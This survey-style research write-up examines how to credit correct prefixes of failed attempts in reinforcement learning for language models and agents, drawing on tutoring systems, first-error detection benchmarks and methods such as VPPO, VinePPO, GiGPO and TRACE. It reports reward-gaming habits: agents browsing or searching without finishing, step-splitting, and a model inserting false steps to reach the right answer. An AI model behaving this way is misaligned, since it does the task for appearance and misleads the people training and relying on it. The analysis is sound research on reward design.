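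Usefulness is hard to check partly because nobody has written down what makes a step useful. Andes contains 550 rules of physics, and VanLehn and colleagues say that a system with only such principles may produce "a huge list of equations, most of which are unnecessary". Experts must know something else that lets them choose the few equations they need. Researchers had built programs that chose equations using search rules, worked examples or general types of problem. The programs all solved problems equally well, so researchers couldn't tell from their success which method human experts use.

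Prank met the same difficulty in logic. Students at the University of Tartu in Estonia had been solving exercises on computers since 1991, and the program checked that each new expression was equivalent to the last. Some students still struggled badly, and Prank's project added a separate check of whether their steps were relevant.

Autexier and colleagues show why judging a step's relevance takes more work than judging its correctness. They collected proofs from 37 students, and four experienced tutors rated each step separately for correctness, size and relevance to the task. Their software judges correctness by trying to derive the student's step from what the student has already established. It agreed with the tutors on 141 of 144 steps from one exercise.

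To judge whether a new assumption is relevant, the software has to search for ways to finish the proof and check whether the assumption appears in any of them. This differs from judging correctness, which depends on what came before the step. The paper gives no accuracy figure for relevance.

### Working out the plan

Whether a true equation is useful can depend on the student's plan. Suppose a student has already written the textbook equation and the given values. These are enough to find the acceleration, so the time equation, though true, only adds an unneeded quantity. But the same equation is essential for a student who plans to find the time first.

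Shapiro's system can narrow down what a student was thinking by working out which basic equations could have led to the student's equation. It measures how the difference between an equation's two sides changes when each quantity moves slightly away from its true value. For the car, these rates of change are:

| Equation | t | s | a | vi | vf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = ½·vf·t | −10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
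| s = ½(vi + vf)t | −10 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| vi = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding 2.5 times the bottom row to the middle row gives the top row, so the student could have combined the standard average-speed equation with the fact that the car starts from rest. Shapiro considers other combinations less likely because they need two equations of motion instead of one. This shows what the student probably knows, but not what the student intends to do with the time.

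The same calculation can test whether an equation adds new information. The unit conversion doesn't, because it repeats a given value. Rewarding new information can differ from rewarding progress. If the student already has the textbook equation, a reward for new information would credit the time equation, which is a detour, because it fixes the value of t. It would not credit the final answer, a = 4 m/s², because that follows from equations already on the page.

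Some systems try to reconstruct the student's plan before they judge anything. For instance, a loop that stops before the last item is a mistake only if the programmer meant to include that item. Johnson and Soloway (1984), in *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors*, argue that this reconstruction is necessary for beginners' programs, which vary widely and usually contain several mistakes. Their system, PROUST, analyses Pascal programs. Johnson and Soloway's *PROUST* explains that the system starts from the program and a description of what the program should do, then searches a library of programming plans and common bugs for the most likely match between the requirements and the code.

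For the car problem, this approach would need a library with at least two plans, one that finds the acceleration directly and one that finds the time first. The time equation would count as progress because it fits the second plan, while the unit conversion would fit neither plan.

PROUST has a whole program to work from, but an early step often fits several plans. VanLehn says that inferring the plan is easy when all of a student's steps belong to just one solution, but hard in general. Andes sometimes asks the student instead, with menus for the quantity to find and the principle to use. VanLehn also warns that students who need a hint may have no coherent plan at all. An agent that failed could also have had no coherent plan, and a judge looking for one might attribute a plan to it anyway.

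### Judging usefulness from the goal

Two older systems could judge whether a step was useful without knowing the student's plan, because their tasks were unusually well suited to this. Burton and Brown (1979), in *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities*, built a coach for the board game *How the West Was Won*. Players combine three numbers into an arithmetic expression and move that number of spaces.

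In one position, the student is on space 38, the opponent is on 39 and the numbers are 2, 1 and 2. The student plays 2 + 1 × 2 and moves four spaces. The move is legal and the arithmetic is right, but there were better options:

- moving one space would send the opponent back
- moving two would land on a town and advance the student to the next one
- moving six, with (2 + 1) × 2, would reach a shortcut

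A computer expert finds the better moves by comparing the results of all the possible ones. The coach needs to infer what the student was thinking only to explain why the student missed them. This is close to measuring whether a step improved the chance of success, but it requires an expert that can evaluate every alternative. That is feasible for three numbers on a 70-space board, but an agent choosing a search query has far too many alternatives.

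While technicians looked for a fault in simulated equipment, Sherlock stepped in only if an action was dangerous. Afterwards, it could replay their solution and point out the steps that had contributed no diagnostic information. A voltage reading, for example, can be accurate and safe but still useless if earlier readings have already settled what it will show. Because every measurement is supposed to help locate the fault, Sherlock could judge a reading by that goal, whatever plan the technician had.

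A judge of failed agent attempts also has the full record, so it can check whether the agent ever used a fact it found. Andes can't check this while a student is still working. That evidence is useful but incomplete, because an agent that ran out of turns may have been about to use the fact. Sherlock's test also doesn't determine when a technician should stop measuring and replace the part.

These systems suggest that a judge can often tell whether a step is valid without knowing the student's plan. To tell whether the step is useful, the judge usually needs to know the plan, or to have a clear goal and a reliable way to measure progress towards it.

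### A tutor's mark and a training reward

A tutor's mark gives students information they can use as they continue the problem. If Andes turns a pointless unit conversion green, the student loses a few seconds and still has to find the acceleration. Students sometimes exploit the feedback, for instance by guessing until the tutor accepts a step, but they also care about finishing their homework and passing exams.

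Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize reward. If a failed attempt earns credit for every true equation, training makes true equations more likely, including pointless ones. Successful attempts can counteract this when they contain fewer pointless steps. But when every attempt in a group fails, there are no successful attempts to counteract it, and prefix credit is supposed to help most in these groups.

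Andes turns a wrong equation red at once, so the student can fix it before it spoils the rest of the solution. But prefix credit usually arrives after the attempt has ended, when the agent can no longer correct anything. Leaving out the yellow category was a reasonable simplification for homework, but a training reward needs to include it.

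## How reliably can the first error be found?

Detectors find the exact first error in roughly six out of ten wrong mathematics solutions. In long agent attempts, even strong general-purpose models usually find it less than a third of the time. VPPO and similar methods depend on this ability because the position of the first error determines which steps get credit.

Researchers in tutoring and in reward modeling both define the task as finding the earliest wrong step, given a problem and a wrong solution split into steps. They usually ignore later errors, since many follow from the first.

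### Diagnosing student work

For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) collected 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems and had teachers mark the first error in each. The solutions came from GPT-3.5 rather than real students. It wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the most common wrong one. Teachers who marked the same solutions agreed well on which step contained the first error, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect).

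Models were much better at noticing that a solution was wrong than at finding the error. Given a reference solution, GPT-3.5 scored 0.97 out of 1 for telling right solutions from wrong ones, but only 0.61 for naming the step where a solution went wrong. Llama 3 70B was the best at naming the step, scoring 0.56 without the reference solution and 0.70 with it. In one comparison, tutoring replies based on a correct description of the error addressed its root cause 82 percent of the time, against 42 percent for replies based on an incorrect one.

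*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested six models on these solutions and on 2,077 others from PRM800K, a dataset of harder problems with longer solutions. Each model saw the student's solution alone, then with a reference solution, then with a corrected version of the student's solution. The table gives the percentage of first errors that four of the models found. Random guessing would find 18 percent on the grade-school problems and 10 percent on the harder ones.

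| Model | Grade school: alone | With reference | With corrected version | Harder: alone | With reference | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. But even a model given the correct solution missed at least a third of the errors.

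### Why a reference solution helps so little

A student may solve the problem in a different way from the reference, so that the steps don't line up. Take the car that starts from rest and reaches 20 metres per second after 50 metres. Suppose the reference finds the acceleration directly, while the student finds the time first and forgets the ½ in the distance formula:

| Line | Reference | Student | Corrected version of the student's solution |
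|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vf² − vi² = 2as | s = vf·t | s = ½·vf·t |
| 2 | 400 = 100a | t = 2.5 | t = 5 |
| 3 | a = 4 | a = 20/2.5 = 8 | a = 20/5 = 4 |

The reference never mentions time, so comparing it with the student's work shows only that the final answers differ. The corrected version follows the student's method, and it differs from the student's work starting at the first line.

Daheim and colleagues tried to line up the steps automatically with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which finds the best overall match between two sequences and allows gaps where one has a step that the other lacks. They used a language model to score how similar two steps were in meaning. On 30 examples that people had aligned by hand, the best version was 61.4 percent accurate, compared with 43.6 percent when the similarity scores were random.

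Srivatsa and colleagues instead had each model rewrite the reference solution to follow the student's method, changing only what was needed. This helped most of the models, and Llama 3 70B gained almost 12 points on the grade-school problems. Qwen2.5-Math got worse. It often left the student's first error in place and added false steps later to force the right final answer, even though it could solve the same problems itself. Across all the models, solving a problem correctly was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution.

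People also struggle with this task when the problems are hard. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators mark 18 solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent on the exact step. Much of their discussion was about exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then drops it. The researchers decided to count false claims made during the exploration as errors, but not the exploration itself.

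### Are early calls harmless?

Liu and colleagues tested VPPO's detector on 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematics solutions with known first errors. VPPO treats the first step that the detector scores below a threshold as the first error. These are the results in percent for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Exact step | Too early | Too late | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
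| 0.5 | 61.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| 0.8 (chosen) | 63.2 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.5 | 34.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the detector does harm only when it places the first error too late, because that is the only mistake that leads VPPO to reward a wrong step. By that standard, the detector is harmless in 92.7 percent of cases.

Calling the first error too early never rewards a wrong step, but the correct steps between the false alarm and the real error lose their credit, and VPPO penalizes them along with the rest of the failure. In the earlier group of four attempts with one success, the credited prefixes of the failures cover 40, 20 and 0 percent of their length. If a false alarm cuts the 40 percent prefix to 20 percent, the group mean falls from 0.325 to 0.3, and the correct steps after the false alarm get −0.3 instead of +0.175. That is slightly worse than the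 −0.25 they would get from outcome reward (without dividing by the standard deviation), because the credit still given to failures raises the group mean.

The difference matters more when every attempt fails. In the earlier group of four failures, with credited prefixes of 40, 20, 20 and 0 percent, the same false alarm gives the affected steps −0.075 instead of +0.4, whereas outcome reward would have had no effect on them.

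These penalties are small, and scattered false alarms should partly average out over many attempts. A consistent bias would be worse. If the detector regularly marks an unusual but valid method as wrong, training will steadily discourage that method, even though preserving alternative methods is one of the main arguments for VPPO.

Late calls may not be random either. Srivatsa and colleagues found that language models tended to place the error too late when the student had misunderstood the question, and slightly too early when the student had left out a quantity or added one. If VPPO's detector has the same tendency, it will sometimes reward careful reasoning that answers the wrong question. VPPO trims a short stretch from the end of each prefix, which offers some protection, but only when the call is slightly late.

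When the detector finds no error at all, VPPO gives no credit to any part of the failed attempt.

### Long agent attempts

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent attempts at repairing software, working in a computer terminal and analysing biological data. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each, and a third settled disagreements. To count as a mistake, a step had to meet three conditions:

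- it is a decision, and not merely a look at the environment
- it is wrong given what the agent knew at the time
- it leads away from any path that could still solve the task

The annotators' agreement on the step (a kappa of 0.73) was about as good as that of Daheim and colleagues' teachers. The researchers turned 1,423 of the attempts into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and tested six large models on it. Here are the percentages of first mistakes that three of them located exactly:

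| Judge | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

No model did better than 26.8 percent on software or 32.3 percent on terminal tasks. Failed biology attempts were much shorter, at about 12 steps, compared with 28 for software and 35 for terminal tasks. The judges often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 49 percent of the software failures. But with prefix credit, a judge that places the mistake three steps late can cause the mistake and two steps that build on it to be rewarded.

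Claude's 7.2 percent probably understates how well it locates mistakes. It found a mistake in only 32 percent of the failed software attempts, and when it did, it named the right step about 23 percent of the time. A judge used in training could be told that the attempt had failed, which would reduce the number of failed attempts in which it finds no mistake.

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters. It labels every step as correct or incorrect, and its reward for judging a failed attempt is

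reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps it accepts × share of wrong steps it catches) + 0.3 if it says that the attempt contains a mistake

Multiplying the two shares stops Scout from labelling everything as correct. Averaging them would give that strategy half the maximum reward, even though it catches no mistakes.

But this reward gives no extra weight to the first mistake. If an attempt has five wrong steps and Scout labels every step correctly except the first wrong one, Scout still earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86. A method that relied on Scout's labels for prefix credit would then reward the first mistake.

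The researchers report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models do. The results they emphasize most come from using Scout to choose the best of several attempts, which raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Those gains are useful, but choosing a good attempt requires only an overall judgement of each one, not locating its first mistake.

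The newest figures vary widely with the test used. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank the steps of a failed attempt by the words and character strings they contain. It found 90.9 percent of errors that researchers had deliberately inserted into attempts, but 27.1 and 37.5 percent of errors in two collections of natural failures.

Inserted errors may leave clues that natural ones don't, since the program still found 86.8 percent of them after the researchers hid the content words. On attempts from agent systems not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 49.0 percent, slightly below the 49.4 percent it would have scored by always guessing the last step. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the score for such a guess. In the attempts behind *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68.1 percent of first errors came at the first step, so a judge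 that always chose that step would score 68.1 percent.

### Does the first mistake cause the failure?

Even a label placed exactly at the first mistake might not show where the agent's chance of success fell. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured that chance, V, along 47 failed software repairs. They rebuilt the exact state of the computer at many points in each attempt and let the agent continue repeatedly from each point, for a total of about 331 continuations per attempt. They then used TRAVERSE's instructions to ask four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake.

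The judges named a step in 162 of their 188 answers. In 66 percent of those 162 answers, V did not fall at the named step. The judges picked the step where V fell most in only 7 answers. The two GPT-6 models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful attempts.

The "7 of 188" result is not as bad as it looks, because the measurements are noisy. In simulations based on the measured values, even the full procedure identified the step with the largest fall in the chance of success only 28 percent of the time. The 66 percent figure is more reliable, because the researchers restarted the agent at least 16 times on each side of most labelled steps. Small falls can still go unnoticed with so few restarts, but large ones were clearly rare, since only 4 of the 95 labelled steps tested this way lowered the chance of success by 0.2 or more.

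The judges may still have been right that those steps were wrong. A mistake barely lowers an agent's chance of success if the agent usually repairs it, and Rahman and colleagues' agents solved the task in about 31 percent of the attempts with a marked mistake. An ordinary step can also lower the chance of success. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success after restarts fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. About 81 percent of the steps with the largest fall in success only read something, which TRAVERSE's definition doesn't count as an error.

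The most worrying result for prefix credit is that 88 of the 162 labels came after the largest fall. A method that rewarded everything before the label would then usually reward the step that did the most damage.

### Failures with no wrong step

In about 43 percent of the failed attempts that Rahman and colleagues studied, the annotators found no single decisive mistake. Similarly, in 30 of the 47 failures that Shen and colleagues studied, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps instead of dropping sharply at one.

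This can happen when the agent carries out a poor strategy without making an error at any step. Suppose it has 100 steps to find which of 2,000 changes to a program introduced a bug. It tests the changes in order, starting with the oldest, and runs out of steps. Every test is accurate and rules something out. If the bug is equally likely to be in any of the changes, the agent's chance of success starts at 5 percent, drops to 2.6 percent after 50 tests and reaches zero after 100. No single test caused the failure, but repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining changes would have found the bug in at most 11 tests.

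A judge could blame the choice of strategy. A flawed strategy was the most common kind of mistake on Rahman and colleagues' list, but they define it as an approach that cannot achieve the goal, and testing changes in order can achieve the goal, given enough steps. *ReCast* (2026) defines the decisive error more broadly, as the earliest step that could be replaced with a better one to rescue the attempt. *DCFA* (2026) extends this idea to failures that no single correction can rescue, by choosing the step whose correction would help most. Under either definition, the first test might count as the error. But the judge would have to know what better options the agent had, as the coach for *How the West Was Won* did, and checking steps for mistakes doesn't provide that knowledge.

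Omissions are even harder to locate because the needed step never appears. The WebShop agent that kept clicking the same size could have bought the product at any of its last eleven steps, so none of them is obviously the first error. Some search agents have learned to keep gathering evidence without ever answering, which creates the same difficulty. A written mathematics solution usually avoids this problem because it ends with an answer. If the student leaves out a necessary calculation, a later line will normally be false, and the judge can mark that line.

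Some definitions of the first error try to include omissions. *ARCHER* (2026) counts a missing tool call and a premature final answer as possible first errors. A premature answer is easy to locate because it is a step, but a missing tool call can be located only if the judge can say when the call should have been made.

Judges may also invent errors. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 error-free physics solutions and told seven models that a wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 percent of the new reports, the models blamed a step in the reasoning and not just the conclusion. A judge that knows an attempt failed may likewise blame one of the agent's steps even when all of them were sound.

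If the detector correctly finds no false step in the bug search or the unfinished purchase, VPPO gives the attempt no credit. This avoids rewarding the poor strategy or the endless clicking, but it also leaves the good search and the right product unrewarded. If the judge instead blames the last step, nearly the whole attempt can count as a good prefix. A checklist of what a finished task must contain, like SQL-Tutor's constraints, would show that the purchase was missing without anyone having to decide when it should have happened.

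## When can a prefix be credited without finding the error?

A prefix can be credited without finding the error if another test shows how far it got. Researchers have tried restarting the model from the end of the prefix, comparing attempts that passed through the same situation, and counting the known intermediate results that an attempt reached. These tests don't require locating an error, so they can also handle failures with no wrong step, such as when the shopping agent never clicked the buy button.

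### Restarting from the prefix

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, built a training method for mathematical reasoning on restarts. At each step of a solution, the current model writes K new continuations from that point, and a program checks their final answers. The share of successes estimates V, the policy's chance of success from there:

estimated V = successes / K

The credit for a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. This measures whether the step helped. A single success also proves that the prefix was viable. Neither result shows whether the steps are correct, because the program checks only final answers.

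The estimate is rough when K is small. Its standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K), so 2 successes in 8 give an estimate of 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.15. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.65.

In the jacket example, the opening search raised V from 0.25 to 0.30. With eight restarts at each point, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.22, too large for a change of 0.05 to be detected reliably. The standard error would fall to half the size of that change with about 640 restarts at each point. Eight restarts would usually be enough to detect the effect of selecting the wrong size, which lowered V by 0.55.

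Training can tolerate noisier estimates than judging a single prefix can, because the errors partly cancel over many attempts. VinePPO, the method Kazemnejad and colleagues developed, used nine continuations by default. It scored higher than both GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict V, on two mathematics datasets with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the smaller model and about two thirds on the larger.

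The researchers also compared VinePPO's estimates with more precise ones from 256 continuations per step, and between 70 and 90 percent were within 0.05. Estimates from nine restarts can only be multiples of one ninth, so most points must have been close to certain success or certain failure. Tasks with many uncertain points would need more restarts.

Restarts can credit a flawed prefix if the model later repairs the error. Samanta and colleagues' programming model, for example, sometimes succeeded from prefixes that still contained the error. Using the change in V reduces this problem, because even a mistake that the model usually repairs tends to lower V a little. But small drops are hard to detect. If V falls from 65 to 58 percent after a wrong click, eight restarts before the click and eight after it will make the click look like an improvement about three times in ten.

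The opposite mistake is to deny credit to a sound prefix that the model can't yet finish. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) collected 601 mathematics problems on which a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 16 attempts. They then gave the model the first ten paragraphs of a solution to each problem by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still failed all 16 attempts on 219 of the problems, although most of those beginnings were presumably sound. Sixteen failures also don't prove that the model can't finish from a prefix, since a model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would fail 16 times in a row 44 percent of the time.

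On the other 382 problems, at least one continuation succeeded. This comparison is fairer than the one in Liu and colleagues' continuation study, because the model had 16 attempts both with the prefix and without it. The result suggests that a good beginning can make a nearly impossible problem solvable, at least when a stronger model writes the beginning.

Agents are harder to restart than mathematics models. A mathematics model can restart by rereading its own text, but rereading doesn't return a shopping agent to the page showing the black jacket. Zhang therefore distinguishes feeding the text back from restoring the environment, and recommends repeating supposedly identical restarts to see how much the results vary on their own. Shen and colleagues restored the environment in their study of software repairs.

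### Comparing attempts that share a state

A training method can sometimes use attempts it has already sampled in place of the restarts. If several attempts begin the same way and then diverge, each one serves as a continuation of the shared beginning.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that GRPO already makes this comparison. Take the earlier group of eight shopping attempts, in which both successes and three of the six failures open with the same search. The five attempts that share the search have an average reward of 0.4, while the whole group averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43. The search's implicit advantage is then

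(0.4 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +0.35

Five times this advantage is +1.73. Ordinary GRPO gives the search the same total, adding +1.73 for each of the two successes and −0.58 for each of the three failures. GRPO therefore has the same effect as a process reward model that scores every shared beginning by the average outcome of the attempts that contain it. The proof assumes that every token (a word or part of a word) counts equally and that the model makes one update per batch.

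This is a form of prefix credit that needs no judge. It measures whether the opening helped compared with the group's other openings.

Sullivan and Koller then looked for shared beginnings in real training runs. With six attempts at each mathematics problem, only 12 of 6,700 groups of attempts had no useful overlap. With 36 attempts per problem, all 1,100 groups had some. This standard is easy to meet, because two attempts that start with the same word can be enough. The share of text in overlapping beginnings grew sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off, so the implicit credit is probably coarsest early in training, when the model has the most to learn.

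Comparing attempts can also teach a policy to avoid a good beginning if it usually fails to continue well from it. Sullivan and Koller had a small model walk down a four-level tree by choosing left or right. One path earned 1, every other path with the same first move lost 1, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. In all five runs, the models trained with GRPO found the best path early but had abandoned it by the end of training. The first move did lead to worse results on average, but only because the policy hadn't learned to continue from it. When the researchers divided each piece of text's contribution to the training update by the number of attempts that shared it, the models took the best path 75 percent of the time.

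GRPO can only compare beginnings that match word for word. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead compares actions taken from the same state. For example, two shopping agents may reach the same product page through different searches. GiGPO compares the results that followed different attempts' actions on that page, and adds this comparison to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt.

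Suppose four attempts reach the same list of search results. Three open the right jacket, and two of those succeed. The fourth opens the wrong jacket and fails. The average reward from this state is 0.5. Subtracting that from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 for opening the right jacket, a total of +0.5, and −0.5 for opening the wrong one. The failed attempt that opened the right jacket still lowers the credit for that click, but the two successes outweigh it.

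Two agents on the same page may be in different states. One may have read earlier that the jacket runs small, while the other may have only one turn left. Zhang explains that comparing logged attempts requires more than matching states. The agent's choice of action must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome, and each action must have some chance of being chosen.

When no state recurs, there is nothing to compare, so GRPO's implicit process reward becomes ordinary outcome reward and GiGPO has only the whole-attempt advantage left. If every attempt in a group fails, the group still provides no signal, even if states recur.

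States are likely to recur less often in open-ended web search, because agents write their own queries and build up different histories. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO averaged 26.5 percent on four search benchmarks and GRPO averaged 29.5 percent. With a 30-billion-parameter model, GiGPO averaged 29.7 percent and GRPO 32.5 percent. A lack of recurring states would explain these results, but the paper doesn't report how often states recurred.

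### Counting known intermediate results

A reference solution can provide a signal even when every attempt fails. Fu and colleagues' method, Progressive Point Matching, has a language model turn the reference into a list of intermediate results, typically 6 to 12 for a mathematics problem. A second model reads each attempt in four sections and marks which results have appeared so far. Each section earns credit for the number of new results it adds:

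credit = results reached after the section − results reached before it

This method gives no credit for repeating a result, so it avoids one problem with rewarding every correct step. The count is a proxy for whether the prefix helped. It doesn't establish that the prefix is correct, because Fu and colleagues tell the judge to accept a correct result even if the reasoning behind it was unsound.

If the reference contains only one route, a correct solution that takes another can score lower than a wrong one. In the car problem, suppose the reference lists the textbook equation, then 400 = 100a, then a = 4. A student who finds the time first and correctly gets a = 4 reaches only the last of these results and scores 1. A student who writes the first two equations and then divides wrongly scores 2.

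Fu and colleagues fix this with a shortcut rule. A result counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so an attempt that reaches the correct answer earns the full score whatever route it took. They prove that, with this rule, the policies with the highest expected score are the same as under outcome reward, provided some policy can always reach the answer.

The rule gives no credit to a valid route that differs from the reference and fails near the end. If the student correctly finds that the car takes 5 seconds and then makes a mistake in the last division, the score is 0. A failed attempt that followed the reference could score 2. In a group where every attempt fails, training would therefore favour the reference's route over an equally good alternative.

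The implementation is also stricter than the proof. The proof requires that a correct final answer count as reaching every other result. But the instructions for building the dependencies in mathematics problems say that the final answer should not replace specific derivations or case analyses, so a correct solution that takes an unusual route can get less than full credit.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on artificial word problems that require 8, 16 or 24 operations. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and compared outcome reward, rewards for logically correct sections, and two versions of point matching. The table gives success rates in percent.

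| Training signal | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Correct sections | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points, one score for the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, credit for each section | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Crediting each section made the biggest difference on the longer problems. Rewarding correctness did worse than outcome reward at every length, which fits the concern that correct work may not be useful. This isn't a clean test of that concern, though, because the correctness judge also saw each section without the ones before it.

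All three process-reward versions in the table also included outcome reward. When Fu and colleagues removed outcome reward from point matching, leaving only partial credit, success on the 24-operation problems fell from 19.1 to 6.3 percent, barely above the untrained model's rate.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the 382 hard problems that it could sometimes solve with ten paragraphs of help. GRPO left its success rate at 0.4 percent. Point matching raised it to 3.5 percent, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.3 to 14.8 percent. These appear to be the training problems, so the figures show that the model could learn from them but are little evidence of how it would do on new problems. After training on a broader collection, point matching scored higher than GRPO on the HMMT 2025 contest (37.9 versus 35.4 percent) but lower on AIME 2025 (53.5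 versus 56.0 percent).

Freedom to depart from the reference can matter a lot. When another variant gave credit only if the model reached the results in the reference's order, success on the hard problems fell to 0.04 percent, below the untrained model. The shortcut rule had a less consistent effect. It raised success from 2.1 to 3.5 percent when training allowed about 4,000 tokens per attempt, but removing it made almost no difference when training allowed 8,000.

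To check their judge, Fu and colleagues had the model continue from longer and longer parts of the reference. They chose judge instructions under which the number of results rose along with the model's success rate. This is a useful check on progress along the reference, but it can't detect whether the judge undervalues other routes.

Point matching also assumes that an attempt can't lose progress. This is reasonable in mathematics, where a model can return to an earlier result after a bad idea. It doesn't hold in a shop, where an agent that finds the right jacket and buys the wrong size can't undo the purchase. A simple count would still credit the agent for finding the jacket.

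### Tracking how predictable the answer becomes

Tao and colleagues use only the final answer as the reference. Their method, TRACE, trains search agents and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. After each tool call, such as a search or opening a page, the frozen model calculates how likely it would be to write the correct answer given everything the agent has seen. TRACE converts this into a gap, d, which shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. The basic credit for a turn is

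credit = log(gap before / gap after)

The logarithm rewards proportional progress, so halving the gap earns about 0.69 whatever its starting size. Reducing the gap from 5.12 to 1.57 earns 1.18, while reducing it from 10.66 to 7.11 earns 0.41, although both reductions are about 3.55.

The total of these credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise it by repeatedly confirming the same fact. In one successful attempt, opening a match report that named a boxing venue earned +5.86, and a later search within the page to confirm the venue earned 0.00.

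TRACE can also assign negative credit. One question asked for the title of a fear-themed activity, and the correct answer was "Leap of Faith". The agent's first three tool calls received +1.47, +0.13 and +1.49. It then searched a page for "loft drop trust exercise", a phrase from its own earlier query, and accepted that as a possible answer. That call received −4.83, and the agent went on to give the wrong answer. The early calls received positive credit without a judge finding the mistake, but the basic credits for the whole attempt had a negative sum.

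The version that Tao and colleagues trained with is less strict. It gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, because a search may be useful only once the agent opens one of the results. The averaging can also credit unproductive turns for later discoveries. In another attempt, a turn with a basic credit of −0.14 came two turns before a search with a credit of +5.44, and averaging raised the earlier turn's credit to about +1.51.

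TRACE averaged 34.0 percent on the four search benchmarks with the smaller model and 38.1 percent with the larger, 4.5 and 5.6 points above GRPO. The gain depended on the balance between turn credit and outcome reward. With the longest look-ahead tested, the smaller model scored 28.9 on one benchmark, below GRPO's 30.0. A large weight on turn credit removed most of the gain. These comparisons come from single training runs, so small differences may be noise.

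TRACE still provides a signal when every attempt fails, unlike comparisons within a group. But it measures whether the transcript makes the answer easier for a frozen model to predict, which may differ from whether the current agent is more likely to succeed. It also depends on a short known answer. A software bug can have many correct fixes, and a good step towards one of them may not make the reference fix more likely.

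### When is credit safe without a diagnosis?

| Test | What it needs | What it supports | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Exact restarts and a way to check success | Viable, or helpful when compared with an earlier point | Too few restarts, repaired mistakes, tasks the policy can't finish |
| Shared states | Attempts that pass through the same state and end differently | Helpful compared with the other attempts | No recurring states, hidden differences, groups with no success |
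| Reference results | A reference solution and a judge | Progress along the reference, as a substitute for helpful | Failed attempts on other valid routes, progress that can be lost |
| Answer predictability | A short known answer and a frozen model | Progress towards the answer, as a substitute for helpful | Long answers or answers with many correct forms |

A prefix can safely be credited without finding the error if its credit rises only when the chance of success rises, and falls again if that chance is lost. Restarts meet this condition if they restore the whole situation, the policy sometimes succeeds, and there are enough restarts to detect a change in the chance of success. Shared states meet it if the agents also have the same relevant information and some of them succeed. A reference meets it only if its measure of progress covers the other valid routes and accounts for actions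 that can't be undone. If none of these methods meets the condition, it is safer to neither reward nor penalize the prefix, as with unrecognized steps.

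## What bad habits has prefix credit produced?

Prefix credit has taught shopping agents to browse without buying, search agents to gather evidence without answering, and mathematics models to split their solutions into needlessly small steps. Other kinds of process reward have produced similar habits, and one led a video-editing agent to keep inspecting its material until it ran out of turns.

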